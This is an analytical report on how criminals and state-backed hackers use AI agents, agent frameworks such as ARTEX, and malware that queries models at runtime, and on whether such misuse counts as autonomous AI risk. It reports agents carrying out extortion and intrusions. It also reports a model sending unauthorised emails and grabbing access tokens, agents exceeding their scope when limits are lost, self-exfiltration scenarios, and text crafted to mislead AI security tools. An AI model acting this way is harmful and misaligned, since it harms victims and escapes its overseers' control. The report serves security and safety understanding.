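# AI agents in criminal operations, and when misuse becomes autonomous AI risk

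## What is the claim, and what does it mean to direct an agent?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools: it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action, until it finishes the task or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers. Criminals and state-backed hackers use them too, to look for weak points in other people's computer systems, to break in, to sort through what they steal and to run frauds. AI companies and researchers usually class these cases as misuse, meaning that a person has done harm with a tool. A newer claim is that this label is going out of date. On this view the agents now do so much of the work, under so little supervision, that the incidents are becoming field trials of long autonomous action by AI systems. As an argument it runs like this:

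1. Operators, the people or groups who set agents their goals and benefit from the results, delegate more of each campaign than they used to.
2. What they delegate includes choices as well as labour.
3. An agent that works under loose supervision may act beyond its instructions.
4. So incidents that analysts file as misuse increasingly bear on what AI systems can do, and might do, without a person.

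Much of the current evidence on delegation comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group of criminals, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the data-theft and extortion collective ShinyHunters, often gave an agent a general goal and left the specifics to it, sometimes without understanding the systems they were stealing from. Agents did nearly all the work in one of the group's thefts, which reached the data of roughly 200 organisations through a single software supplier.

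Anthropic's main business is AI models, not security products, but it is describing abuse of its own product, and it chose the most notable and novel cases over typical ones. These cases are enough to establish that heavy delegation happens, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. The word "more" in premise 1 also requires a comparison over time, which hand-picked cases can't provide.

The conclusion also combines two claims. The first, that incidents bear on what AI systems *can* do without a person, is fairly modest, and delegation alone largely supports it. The second, that incidents bear on what AI systems *might* do, is much stronger and depends on premise 3, which is about agents exceeding their instructions.

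### Agents, operators and the stages of an intrusion

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called a framework, gives it tools and a memory, and often divides the work among several agents. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, who may or may not have had state backing, in which a lead agent split up jobs and assigned them to many other agents working in parallel. The framework saved target lists and standing instructions between sessions, and some of the work continued while the operators were away.

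An agent's operator is the party whose goal it serves, whether or not that party owns it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) divides misuse into cases where a malicious actor deploys their own agent and cases where they hijack someone else's. A hijacker becomes the operator for as long as the agent serves the hijacker's goal, even though another party built it and is paying for it.

Many of these campaigns are intrusions, that is, unauthorised entries into computer systems. In plain words the stages are:

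- choosing a target;
- looking for a way in, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who will believe a false story;
- getting in;
- spreading from the first machine or account to others that hold more;
- taking data;
- getting paid, through extortion, resale or direct theft.

Spies usually stop once they have the data, and criminals don't always choose a victim before finding a way in. Anthropic found that most of the intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen login details, which the operators collected in bulk. Whoever a working password belonged to became the victim. This complicates the finding that people still set the targets, because an operator who orders a wide search chooses only the kind of victim, and the search determines which ones. In the Chinese-speaking group's reconnaissance, each round's findings expanded the list of targets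 for the next.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as harm that a user intentionally causes with an AI system, against the developer's intent. An accident is harm that nobody intended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a company's agent told to reduce the number of customers who leave. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages lower the cancellation rate, and it escalates to harassment. The company wanted satisfied customers, but the agent pursued a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal.

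Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, adds that there is no clear path to regaining control. One disobedient act therefore falls well short of loss of control, and *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, makes this distinction explicitly. Some researchers use the phrase more loosely for any single act outside an agent's authority, so their percentages may include acts that don't meet the stricter definitions.

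People distinguish misuse from the other two because in misuse a person chooses to do harm. When a gang empties a company's accounts, the gang's choices explain who suffered and why, and the theft would not have happened without them. When a well-meaning company's agent harasses customers, explaining the harm means looking at how people trained, instructed and supervised the agent.

The remedies also differ. DeepMind's researchers sort risks by which actor has bad intent because stopping a bad person means keeping dangerous capabilities away from them, while stopping a bad AI system means overseeing and restraining it. These remedies can conflict, because a model that does what its user wants also does what a criminal user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that, for future generally intelligent systems, many current techniques for making AI pursue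 its users' goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Public bodies divide the work in a similar way. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. The same review warns that overestimating control risks could draw regulators away from more immediate and measurable harms. So it can be harmful to reclassify criminal incidents from misuse to loss of control too readily, as well as to leave them classified as misuse.

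Anthropic's safety documents distinguish human misuse of a model from risks that start with the model's own behaviour. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that the company's safety policy at first took effect mainly for high-stakes human misuse, with separate commitments for the second kind of risk. By February 2026, that kind had its own chapters in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers four catastrophic risks. For chemical weapons and known biological ones, the AI's role is "uplift", meaning that it helps a human attacker do more than that person could have managed alone. For sabotage, where a model tampers with the organisation using it, the role is "AI autonomously causing harm". The companion *Sabotage Risk Report* excludes any threat in which intentional harmful acts by people play a central role.

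Under that rule, a criminal campaign counts as human misuse, however much of it an agent ran. But Anthropic's conditions for sabotage are mostly about how closely people supervise a model's work, rather than who is using it. Anthropic considers harm from sabotage very unlikely if people review and iterate on everything a model does, but "highly plausible" if models routinely carry out significant technical work with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and on the monitoring. The scenario concerns AI developers and governments, where the stakes are far higher than in an ordinary extortion case, so the conclusion doesn't transfer directly to criminal operations, though the same working conditions might apply there. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from its models "very low but not negligible" in February, and an outside commentary on the successor report, *Anthropic's August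 2026 Risk Report* (2026), records a rise to "low".

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* allows its risk categories to overlap. Its example is a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the files that make up the model. The claim about criminal agents reverses the roles, with a malicious person recruiting an AI system that then does more than the person asked. This case is easy to overlook. *Who Owns This Agent?* sorts the harms caused by well-meaning operators' agents by what went wrong, such as pursuing a proxy for the intended goal, but sorts those caused by malicious operators' agents only by who was harmed. An agent that misreads a criminal's goal therefore has no obvious place in the scheme. Nor does a person's deliberate involvement rule out loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*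 (2026), a research agenda, counts people's deliberate release of highly agentic systems as one way it could happen.

### Labour, judgement and refusal

A person directs an agent by making decisions that can change or stop what it does next. Because these decisions have to come before the action, someone who reads the stolen files after a theft is not directing that theft, though they may be directing the next one.

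People contribute to a campaign in three ways that are easy to confuse: they supply labour, they supply judgement, and they can refuse to go on. Suppose a man and four hired helpers run an invoice fraud against small building firms. The helpers write the messages, answer the replies and track payments. The man decides which firms to approach, how much to ask for and when to drop a victim who has become suspicious. Any of the five can refuse to go on. A helper might refuse after seeing from a reply that a firm will miss its payroll if it pays. The boss might call it off out of pity, or because a bankruptcy would attract the police.

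If the fraudster now replaces his helpers with an AI agent, the agent does almost all the work. But he still picks the firms each morning, sets the sums and reads the replies in the evening. A log of the campaign would contain thousands of actions by the agent and perhaps a dozen by him, but his actions decide who gets robbed and whether the fraud continues the next day. He still exercises judgement and can still refuse to go on. Because he makes the most important decisions, it would be wrong to conclude from the number of actions that the AI ran the fraud.

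Replacing four people with an agent still removes a safeguard, because any of them could have quit or told someone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists this among the ways AI could make misuse worse, since a bad actor needs less help from other people as more actions become automatable. The agent might refuse, because developers train models to decline crimes, but it can't be relied on to do so. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report simulations in which agents from leading developers helped users commit fraud.

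Suppose the man grows tired of the morning list and tells the agent to find its own firms and raise what it can. Judgement over the victims has then moved to the agent too. "Judgement" here means only settling which option gets acted on, and implies nothing about what goes on inside the model. The man can still refuse an action, but only if he sees it in time. If he checks once a week, the firm with the payroll will already have paid. Human direction acts as a screen when it stops some harmful acts that the agent would otherwise carry out. An operator who doesn't look stops very few of them, even if he would have objected to many.

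The same sorting applies to real campaigns, including GTG-1002, a suspected state-backed operation that Anthropic described in November 2025, and JADEPUFFER, a criminal attack that may have run with nobody directing it. We can know that most of a campaign's work was automated without knowing who made the decisions or who could have stopped it.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ties propensity to real deployment, with real instructions and safety measures in place, so behaviour in an artificial test is only indirect evidence of it. *SysAdmin* argues that loss of control requires both the capability to escape human steering and the propensity to use it.

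A model's tendency to do something and its ability to do it can change independently, which is why developers assess them separately. In one scenario in the February report, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there. Anthropic counted the model's apparent lack of any tendency to try this as a moderate source of reassurance, and its limited ability to fund itself afterwards as a separate, weak one. A more capable successor would weaken the second reassurance without affecting the first.

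The premises depend on these to different degrees. Delegating labour requires a capable agent with a propensity to go along with crime, because a model that could break into a bank but always refused would be no use to a gang. Delegating choices requires more capability, because the agent has to assess an unfamiliar system and pick a sensible next step. It also requires an operator who is willing to let the agent decide.

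Premise 3 is mainly about propensity, and it doesn't require a hostile one. In tests before its release, Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. It sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and in internal use it aggressively acquired the digital tokens that grant access to accounts. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the goal of finishing the assigned work and found no sign of a hidden aim. These are a developer's findings about its own model, though they are unflattering.

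An agent can exceed its instructions through forgetting as well as eagerness. On a long job, the software condenses the model's working record, and the agent's scope (the targets and methods its instructions allow) can be lost. In experiments on legitimate tasks, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports violations in 87% of runs where the condensed record omitted the limits and in none where it kept them. Omitting the limits had little effect unless an unsafe action was also available to the agent. The experiments were designed to provoke the failure, so 87% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

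When a thief tells an agent to steal and it does, the incident is decent evidence of the agent's capability, because breaking into a system takes the same skill regardless of who wanted it done. The evidence is weaker if a person quietly helped with the hard parts. The incident is little evidence of the agent's propensities, beyond its obedience. To learn what an agent might do without a person directing it, investigators need to find where it departed from its orders, such as by taking a file nobody had asked for or choosing a target outside the list.

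## How far have criminals moved from asking AI for advice to letting it act?

Premise 1 is that operators delegate more of each campaign than they used to. In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic labels the case GTG-2002 in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). It potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

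The agent worked inside the victims' networks. It checked thousands of possible entry points for weaknesses, collected passwords, wrote malicious software and copied personal, medical and financial records. It then sorted the records, used each victim's finances to decide how much to demand, and drafted a ransom note to match. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

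The operator set the goal and gave the agent a standing file of preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. In a session summary that Anthropic simulated to illustrate the case, the operator also supplies the initial access details and makes specific requests, such as repairing a broken tool or finding the financial systems. Anthropic describes the file as a statement of preferences and says the agent made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get in, which data to take and how to word the threats. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, made a stronger claim to The Verge, quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

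But Anthropic also describes the agent as a consultant that gave guidance during live break-ins, which suggests that a person was acting on its advice. "End-to-end" probably means that the AI took part in every stage, not that it ran every stage alone.

Even so, GTG-2002 differed from other uses that Anthropic described at the time because the agent itself ran commands on the victim's machines. North Korean state operatives, for example, relied on Claude to get and keep programming jobs under false identities, and seemed unable to do the work without it, but they asked Claude for output and then used it themselves.

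### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. They added theirs so that a user who had built working malware would score above zero even if no victim had been identified. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not how likely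 an attack is to succeed.

Most of these users (574, or 69%) used AI to build offensive tools, nearly always malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to spread from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Yet 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, which is an agent. Using an agent is therefore weak evidence that someone delegated an attack to it, since many people use agents just to write software.

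The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, the figure most relevant to premise 1, rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also found more low-skilled and mid-skilled users using AI in live operations. Looking up accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. All four changes fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

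These changes are modest, though. The most popular techniques and the median number of techniques per account stayed much the same, and the later stages of an intrusion remained rare throughout. The share of cases above the cut-off rose from 33% to 56%, but the change in behaviour may have been smaller if many cases had been just below the cut-off. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may also have contributed.

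Their other main finding is that using many techniques is now a weaker sign of skill. Analysts used to associate a wide range of techniques with experienced, well-funded groups because each technique took time to learn, but a novice can now ask a model for a method he has never studied. The median account in the sample used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a mature operation five years ago. That comparison is their professional judgement, since the sample contains no accounts from before AI.

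In the sample, breadth was only weakly correlated with risk, at 0.27 where 1 would be perfect agreement, and accounted for about 7% of the variation in risk. The correlation for technical skill was almost the same, at 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself. The operator of GTG-1002, the suspected state-backed campaign, received the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the campaign's framework, which let the agent move from one stage of an intrusion to the next without waiting for a person, a capability that has no entry in ATT&CK.

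Using AI to spread through a network was the best single marker of a high-risk user. The 54 people who did so had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. However, the researchers appear to give such activities extra weight in the score, which would explain part of the gap.

The sample has a serious selection bias. It includes only users whom one company detected, banned and knew enough about to classify, so it misses criminals who hid well and those who used another developer's model. The bias could run in either direction, because the requirement for detail probably favours heavy users, while the most capable operators may be the hardest to catch. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but this sample can't establish that.

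### From conversation to unattended runs

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminal and espionage operations that gave AI widely varying degrees of autonomy. At the low end, people talked to Claude much as they would to an engineering colleague, and it helped them write malware or build phishing kits. In the middle, the model carried out operations while a person made each decision about targets, as in GTG-20006, an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state. At the high end, groups of agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and stole data from several victims in parallel, for hours or days, with minimal supervision. The people running these agents included the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, another financially motivated criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, and a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European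 political organisations.

The same operator can appear at more than one point on this range, so "autonomous" describes individual tasks better than whole campaigns. GTG-20006's operators chose their own targets, but they also left scheduled jobs running that renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files with no person involved. In one GTG-50020 process, the operator wrote a scope file for each target; in another, agents attacked live web applications unsupervised. The Chinese-speaking espionage group surveyed foreign governments automatically and kept its hands-on work for victims inside China.

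Anthropic adds two caveats. First, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them and remained heavily involved in selecting targets, turning the results into money and reviewing what the agents had found. Second, more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more severe, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Automation mainly reduces the effort each attack takes. A small company that wasn't worth a week of a skilled criminal's time may be worth an afternoon of an agent's, so more victims become attractive, but the theft from each needn't be worse.

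The first caveat is hard to reconcile with the account of GTG-2002. In 2025 Anthropic credited the agent with decisions about targeting and monetisation, which it thinks people still made in 2026. Taken literally, this means one criminal in 2025 had handed over more judgement than most later operators did. More likely, Anthropic now describes the same arrangement more carefully. The agent drew up "profit plans" that listed several ways to exploit a victim's data, which could be described either as making the strategic decisions or as preparing options for a person to choose from.

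Either way, the two reports are better evidence that criminals can get more work done with AI than that they let it make more of the decisions. More work now happens in parallel, and more kinds of operator can organise it. Premise 2 describes a trend only if people have given up choices they used to make, which is harder to show.

### Frameworks that anyone can download

Some groups built their own frameworks for this kind of work, but others no longer have to, because developers have published frameworks that let AI agents carry out penetration tests. These tests are authorised attacks that security firms make on a client's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. The software works in much the same way whether or not the target's owner has agreed. Anthropic found that several operations in its September report, including those of the criminal GTG-50020 and the French-speaking hacktivist,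 ran on these public frameworks or derivatives of them.

Trend Micro's *バイブハッキング* ("Vibe hacking") describes two campaigns against government agencies and financial institutions in Latin America. Two unidentified groups with no known connection used agents in similar ways, from the first break-in to the removal of data. The researchers, from the security vendor TrendAI, take the similarity as a sign that the practice has spread widely among attackers.

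In October 2026 TrendAI published an analysis of three server set-ups that attackers had used against Japanese organisations. The operators are unidentified, and although all three worked in simplified Chinese, that doesn't establish where they were, who employed them or whether they knew each other. According to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), one operator used an open-source testing framework called CyberStrikeAI to divide an attack among 44 agents, which handled every stage from looking for weaknesses to stealing data and writing a report. Within a short period in October, the system checked at least 19 organisations for exploitable flaws, at least 16 of them in Japan.

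According to NDTV, each target received a report in the same format with its own log of evidence, and TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign of a structured, automated process. The number 44 reflects how the operator divided up the work, not how capable the agents were, since one underlying model can play many roles. TrendAI did not identify the models. It confirmed serious compromises at some targets but found no evidence of success at most of them.

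The other two operators gave AI a smaller role. One used a language model to plan attacks and develop tools, and stole land records, business records, passwords and email. The other ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 and apparently used AI only to help write tools. TrendAI is confident of this from the style of the scripts but has no direct evidence. Operators at very different points on Anthropic's range were therefore attacking the same country in the same year. One who used AI as an assistant carried out a substantial theft, while the 44 agents mostly have no proven success.

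TrendAI also found that the weaknesses hadn't changed much. They were old systems open to the internet and default passwords that nobody had changed. Nicholas Butts, who works on AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, which also sells security products, told NDTV he thinks attackers still get in by easy routes that have existed for years, and that AI helps them do more once they are inside.

The fastest-spreading example is ARTEX, which a developer using the name "Autumn-27" released in July 2026. The user connects it to an outside supplier's model, since it has none of its own, and states an objective in ordinary language, which its agents turn into commands. The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November 2026 that attackers were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) lists the FBI's main concerns: people with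 minimal expertise can carry out sophisticated attacks, small groups can run several at once, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In one set of financially motivated attacks, attackers stole personal information about about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

The FBI blames both criminals and state-aligned hackers, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI sounds alarm over AI hacking tool that can breach US networks* (2026). In many cases, nobody outside the operation knows which group is responsible. The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026) reports that a security subsidiary of the Japanese company GMO Internet Group traced a wave of attacks on Japanese companies to ARTEX. The subsidiary found six servers launching the attacks but did not identify who ran the servers.

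The developer withdrew the code on 8 October and called its use in attacks "entirely contrary to" the project's intentions. By then other people had copies, and modified and commercial versions still circulate. In the cases Anthropic reports, the company can ban an account and cut off the operator's access to the model, at least for a while. But the author of a public framework can't recall it, and an operator who loses one model can connect the framework to another. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, so much of this activity would never appear in Anthropic's data.

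### What the attackers' own records contain

According to Mousicos's *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (2026), researchers at the security vendor Check Point examined attackers' own installations of ARTEX, which contained the operators' goals, the models they had chosen and each step the agents took. In one campaign, the agents produced over 400,000 messages across 292 targets, or about 1,400 per target, and the operator sent no instructions after the initial set-up. Pedro Drimel Nato, who leads a malware analysis team at Check Point, found that operators mostly just check progress once they have set a goal.

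This is better evidence of delegation than most because it comes from records of what the operators typed. It is still limited, because vendors benefit when customers fear automated attacks, and the installations researchers can see may belong to careless operators, who may also supervise least. Message counts measure activity, most of which may have achieved nothing. An operator who gives no new instructions may still be directing the system by checking its progress and deciding whether to switch it off. The records do show that at least one operator let agents work through a very long list of targets without steering them.

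That is a change from the start of the year. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. In research settings, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. Check Point's agents also made mistakes. But agents may become useful to criminals well before they become reliable, because an operator with 292 targets can tolerate a failure rate that would ruin an attack on a single target.

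Amazon gathered another set of records through decoy systems, which it runs to attract and study attackers. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, the decoys recorded agents at work, and Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved. Among other things, the agents were looking for stolen access to AI models. Amazon, which sells security services as part of its cloud business, could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere, as IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes. An agent's report of its own success is weak evidence unless somebody checks the victim's systems.

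### How common is it?

The published figures can easily give a false impression of scale. The FBI's alert mentions more than 2,250 customer organisations in connection with an attack on users of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. According to IBTimes UK, that figure counts organisations where the attackers tried to sign in, though some press reports describe it as access to all of them. The alert also cites more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes installations on private networks. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) notes that the FBI gave no total for organisations breached.

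CrowdStrike, also a security vendor, attributes about 140 breaches in 11 days to a China-linked group using ARTEX, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). If that is right, a single group can do a lot of damage quickly, and a large number of victims doesn't necessarily mean a large number of operators.

JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, led a wider search with help from overseas security firms. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the search found around 1,000 suspected servers online since October 2026, most of them hosting platforms such as ARTEX. Ken Sajo, an analyst at the centre, thinks the use of AI in cyberattacks is still at an early stage. The server count does not show how many crimes were committed or how many people were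 involved, since one operator can rent dozens of servers.

To measure how common agent-run operations are, investigators would need to know the share of comparable crimes in which agents did the work. They have some overall totals. TrendAI's *Deep Research* counts 607 security incidents that organisations in Japan disclosed in the first nine months of 2026, already more than the 594 in all of 2025. But the total doesn't separate incidents involving agents from the rest, and ARTEX became available only in July, so it can't explain the earlier incidents.

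The number of agent-run crimes is even harder to obtain, because a victim's logs show what happened on the system but not whether a person or a model chose to do it. Proving that an attacker used AI "remains operationally difficult", according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026). Sophos, which sells security products, could prove it in one case because the attacker's development framework was still on a device it could access. Investigators who find only the damage may undercount agent-run crimes by attributing them to people. Companies that publish their most remarkable cases make these crimes seem more common than they are, and nobody knows which error is larger.

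## How does malware that consults a language model while it runs work?

ARTEX and similar frameworks run on the attacker's own servers, but some malware contacts a language model from the victim's machine. The use of AI is easier to prove in these cases because the program must contain a way to reach the model. It usually contains its prompts too, so an investigator who obtains a copy can read what the developer asked the model to do. These prompts are useful evidence for premise 2, that operators delegate choices as well as labour.

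### From fixed instructions to runtime queries

A person decides what ordinary malware does. A program that steals documents, for example, contains the commands for finding and copying them, and it runs the same commands on every machine it infects. To change what it does, an operator sends new commands through a command-and-control server, a computer that infected machines contact for instructions.

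This is still true if an AI wrote the program. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, analysts describe CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two pieces of malware that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had apparently padded both with useless code to disguise their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for example, contains 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting. But the padding was in place before the programs reached a victim, and neither needs a model to run. (Google, the source of much of the evidence on AI-enabled malware, sells security products and also makes the Gemini models that several of these programs query.)

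A runtime model query is a request that malware sends to a language model while it is running on a victim's machine. The full cycle has five steps:

1. The program collects a description of its situation, such as the type of computer or what is on the screen.
2. It sends a request to a model.
3. The model returns code, commands or a choice from a list.
4. The program runs what it received.
5. It describes the new situation to the model and starts again.

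Many of these programs skip the first step and send a request that the author wrote in advance. Many also stop after the fourth step. Those programs are not agents, because they never return the results of the model's instructions to the model.

Malware developers do this mainly to avoid detection. Security software recognises a lot of malware by comparing files with known samples. This method works less well if the harmful code arrives only after infection and differs from one machine to the next.

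### What the model supplies

The best-documented use against real victims is PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls LameHug. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it against Ukraine in June 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator. It queried a Qwen model, hosted on the Hugging Face platform, for commands to gather information about the computer and its network and to collect the user's documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. APT28 kept developing the program, and later samples were better disguised.

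PROMPTSTEAL's requests to the model already specified what information to collect, which folders to search and where to put the copies, which left the model very little to decide. A competent programmer could have written the commands into the malware instead. PROMPTSTEAL also sent its results to the attackers and not back to the model, so it was not an agent.

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found the same month, was designed to rewrite itself by requesting new versions of its code from Gemini that antivirus software would fail to recognise. One variant was meant to do this every hour. Google doesn't know who wrote it, though the file names suggest someone after money. It appeared to be still in testing, because the author had switched off the rewriting function in one version and built in a limit on requests to Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that it could not yet compromise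 a victim's device or network, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

If the rewriting works, the new copy looks different but does exactly what the old one did. Using a language model for this is new, but malware authors were varying their code automatically long before such models existed.

HONESTCUE uses a language model to write one missing part of its code. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes samples from September 2025 that had Gemini write the code for downloading and launching further malware. Google could not connect HONESTCUE to any known group and suspects one person or a small team with limited skills, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. Google's May report describes HONESTCUE as rewriting itself, as PROMPTFLUX does, but the February report is probably more reliable because it is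 more detailed and contrasts the two programs on this point.

QuietVault steals the tokens that give programmers access to GitHub and NPM, two services for sharing code. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for other secrets, and copies what it finds to a public GitHub page. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it as seen in real operations, but its entry doesn't include an operator or any later history. A model is more useful here than in PROMPTSTEAL because passwords and keys can be in almost any file and in many formats, and a fixed search would miss some of them. If the installed tool is a coding agent, the thief briefly controls an agent that the victim set up.

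Academic researchers, not criminals, built PromptLock, the most famous of these programs. In August 2025 ESET (2025), a security vendor, announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning malware that locks or steals files and demands payment. The samples came from VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files. They used a freely available model to write scripts while running that searched a machine, copied data and encrypted it. ESET considered PromptLock a proof of concept. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at the New York University engineering school, built it with colleagues. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains that the confusion over its origin began when the team uploaded its prototype. There were no victims, and according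 to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program won't function outside a laboratory.

ESET acknowledged in a correction that the university's prototype "closely resembles" its samples, but kept its claim to have found the first AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible as a description of the software, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used it.

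*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the prototype could go from exploring a machine to writing an extortion note. It found most of what it was looking for, its generated code ran reliably, and its notes were credible and tailored to the victim. It used modest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the researchers left out the ability to spread to other machines, survive a restart or avoid detection with advanced methods, and a real intruder would need at least some of these.

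FruitShell, the last family on Google's 2025 list, is a publicly available program that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Google has seen it used in operations. It doesn't query a language model while it runs, but it contains text intended to mislead security products that use language models.

### Does the model choose what happens next?

Security companies often describe this kind of malware as autonomous. Self-spreading worms were already infecting computers without a person directing them decades before language models, so autonomy in that sense isn't new. A model could add judgement about what to do in circumstances the malware's author didn't foresee, but PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE barely use it for that. In each of them, a person fixed the plan and left part of it for the model to fill in.

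Malware hands much more control to a model when the model's answer determines what the malware tries to achieve next, as well as how. It is like a burglar letting a helper decide whether to take the papers from a desk, hide until morning or try the office next door, rather than just which drawer to open first. PromptLock did this to a small extent. ESET found that it could determine whether to copy data or encrypt it, although it followed instructions written by the researchers who built it.

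In 2026 two families went further. PROMPTSPY is a hidden remote-access program for Android phones that ESET first identified. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and the program performs it, moving through the phone's menus step by step. This is close to a full agent loop. The only known goal is to keep the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps so that it stays active. Because a separate part of the program supplies the goal, Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the developers meant to add others.

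A person still sets the malware's goal. Google's analysis describes how PROMPTSPY's operators can restart the program remotely and change the servers and model access it uses. This lets them intervene, whether or not they do, although Google writes of such malware executing commands "devoid of human supervision". Google names neither the operators nor any victims. It disabled the associated assets and found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

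CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, comes closer than any other known malware family to letting models choose objectives. Fetterman (2026) describes it in *The Closed Quorum*, written for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products. Once installed, the program needs no orders from a person or from the attacker's server. It asks up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, to choose its next action, and carries out the one with the most votes.

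According to Xakep's *Малварь ClosedQuorum использует Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen и Mistral для принятия решений* (2026), the malware sends the models the computer's name, its Windows version and whether the malware has administrator rights. The models can then direct the malware to steal data, hide malicious code inside another program, maintain long-term access to the computer or move to other machines. The last option does nothing in the sample Talos examined, because the developer had not written the code for it.

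DeepSeek's vote breaks ties, so it has more influence than any of the other three models. When all four answer, DeepSeek's choice loses only if no other model supports it and at least two others agree on an alternative. The extra models seem more useful as backups than for improving the decision. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) quotes Fetterman as explaining that using several providers makes the malware more likely to reach a decision when one or two fail to respond.

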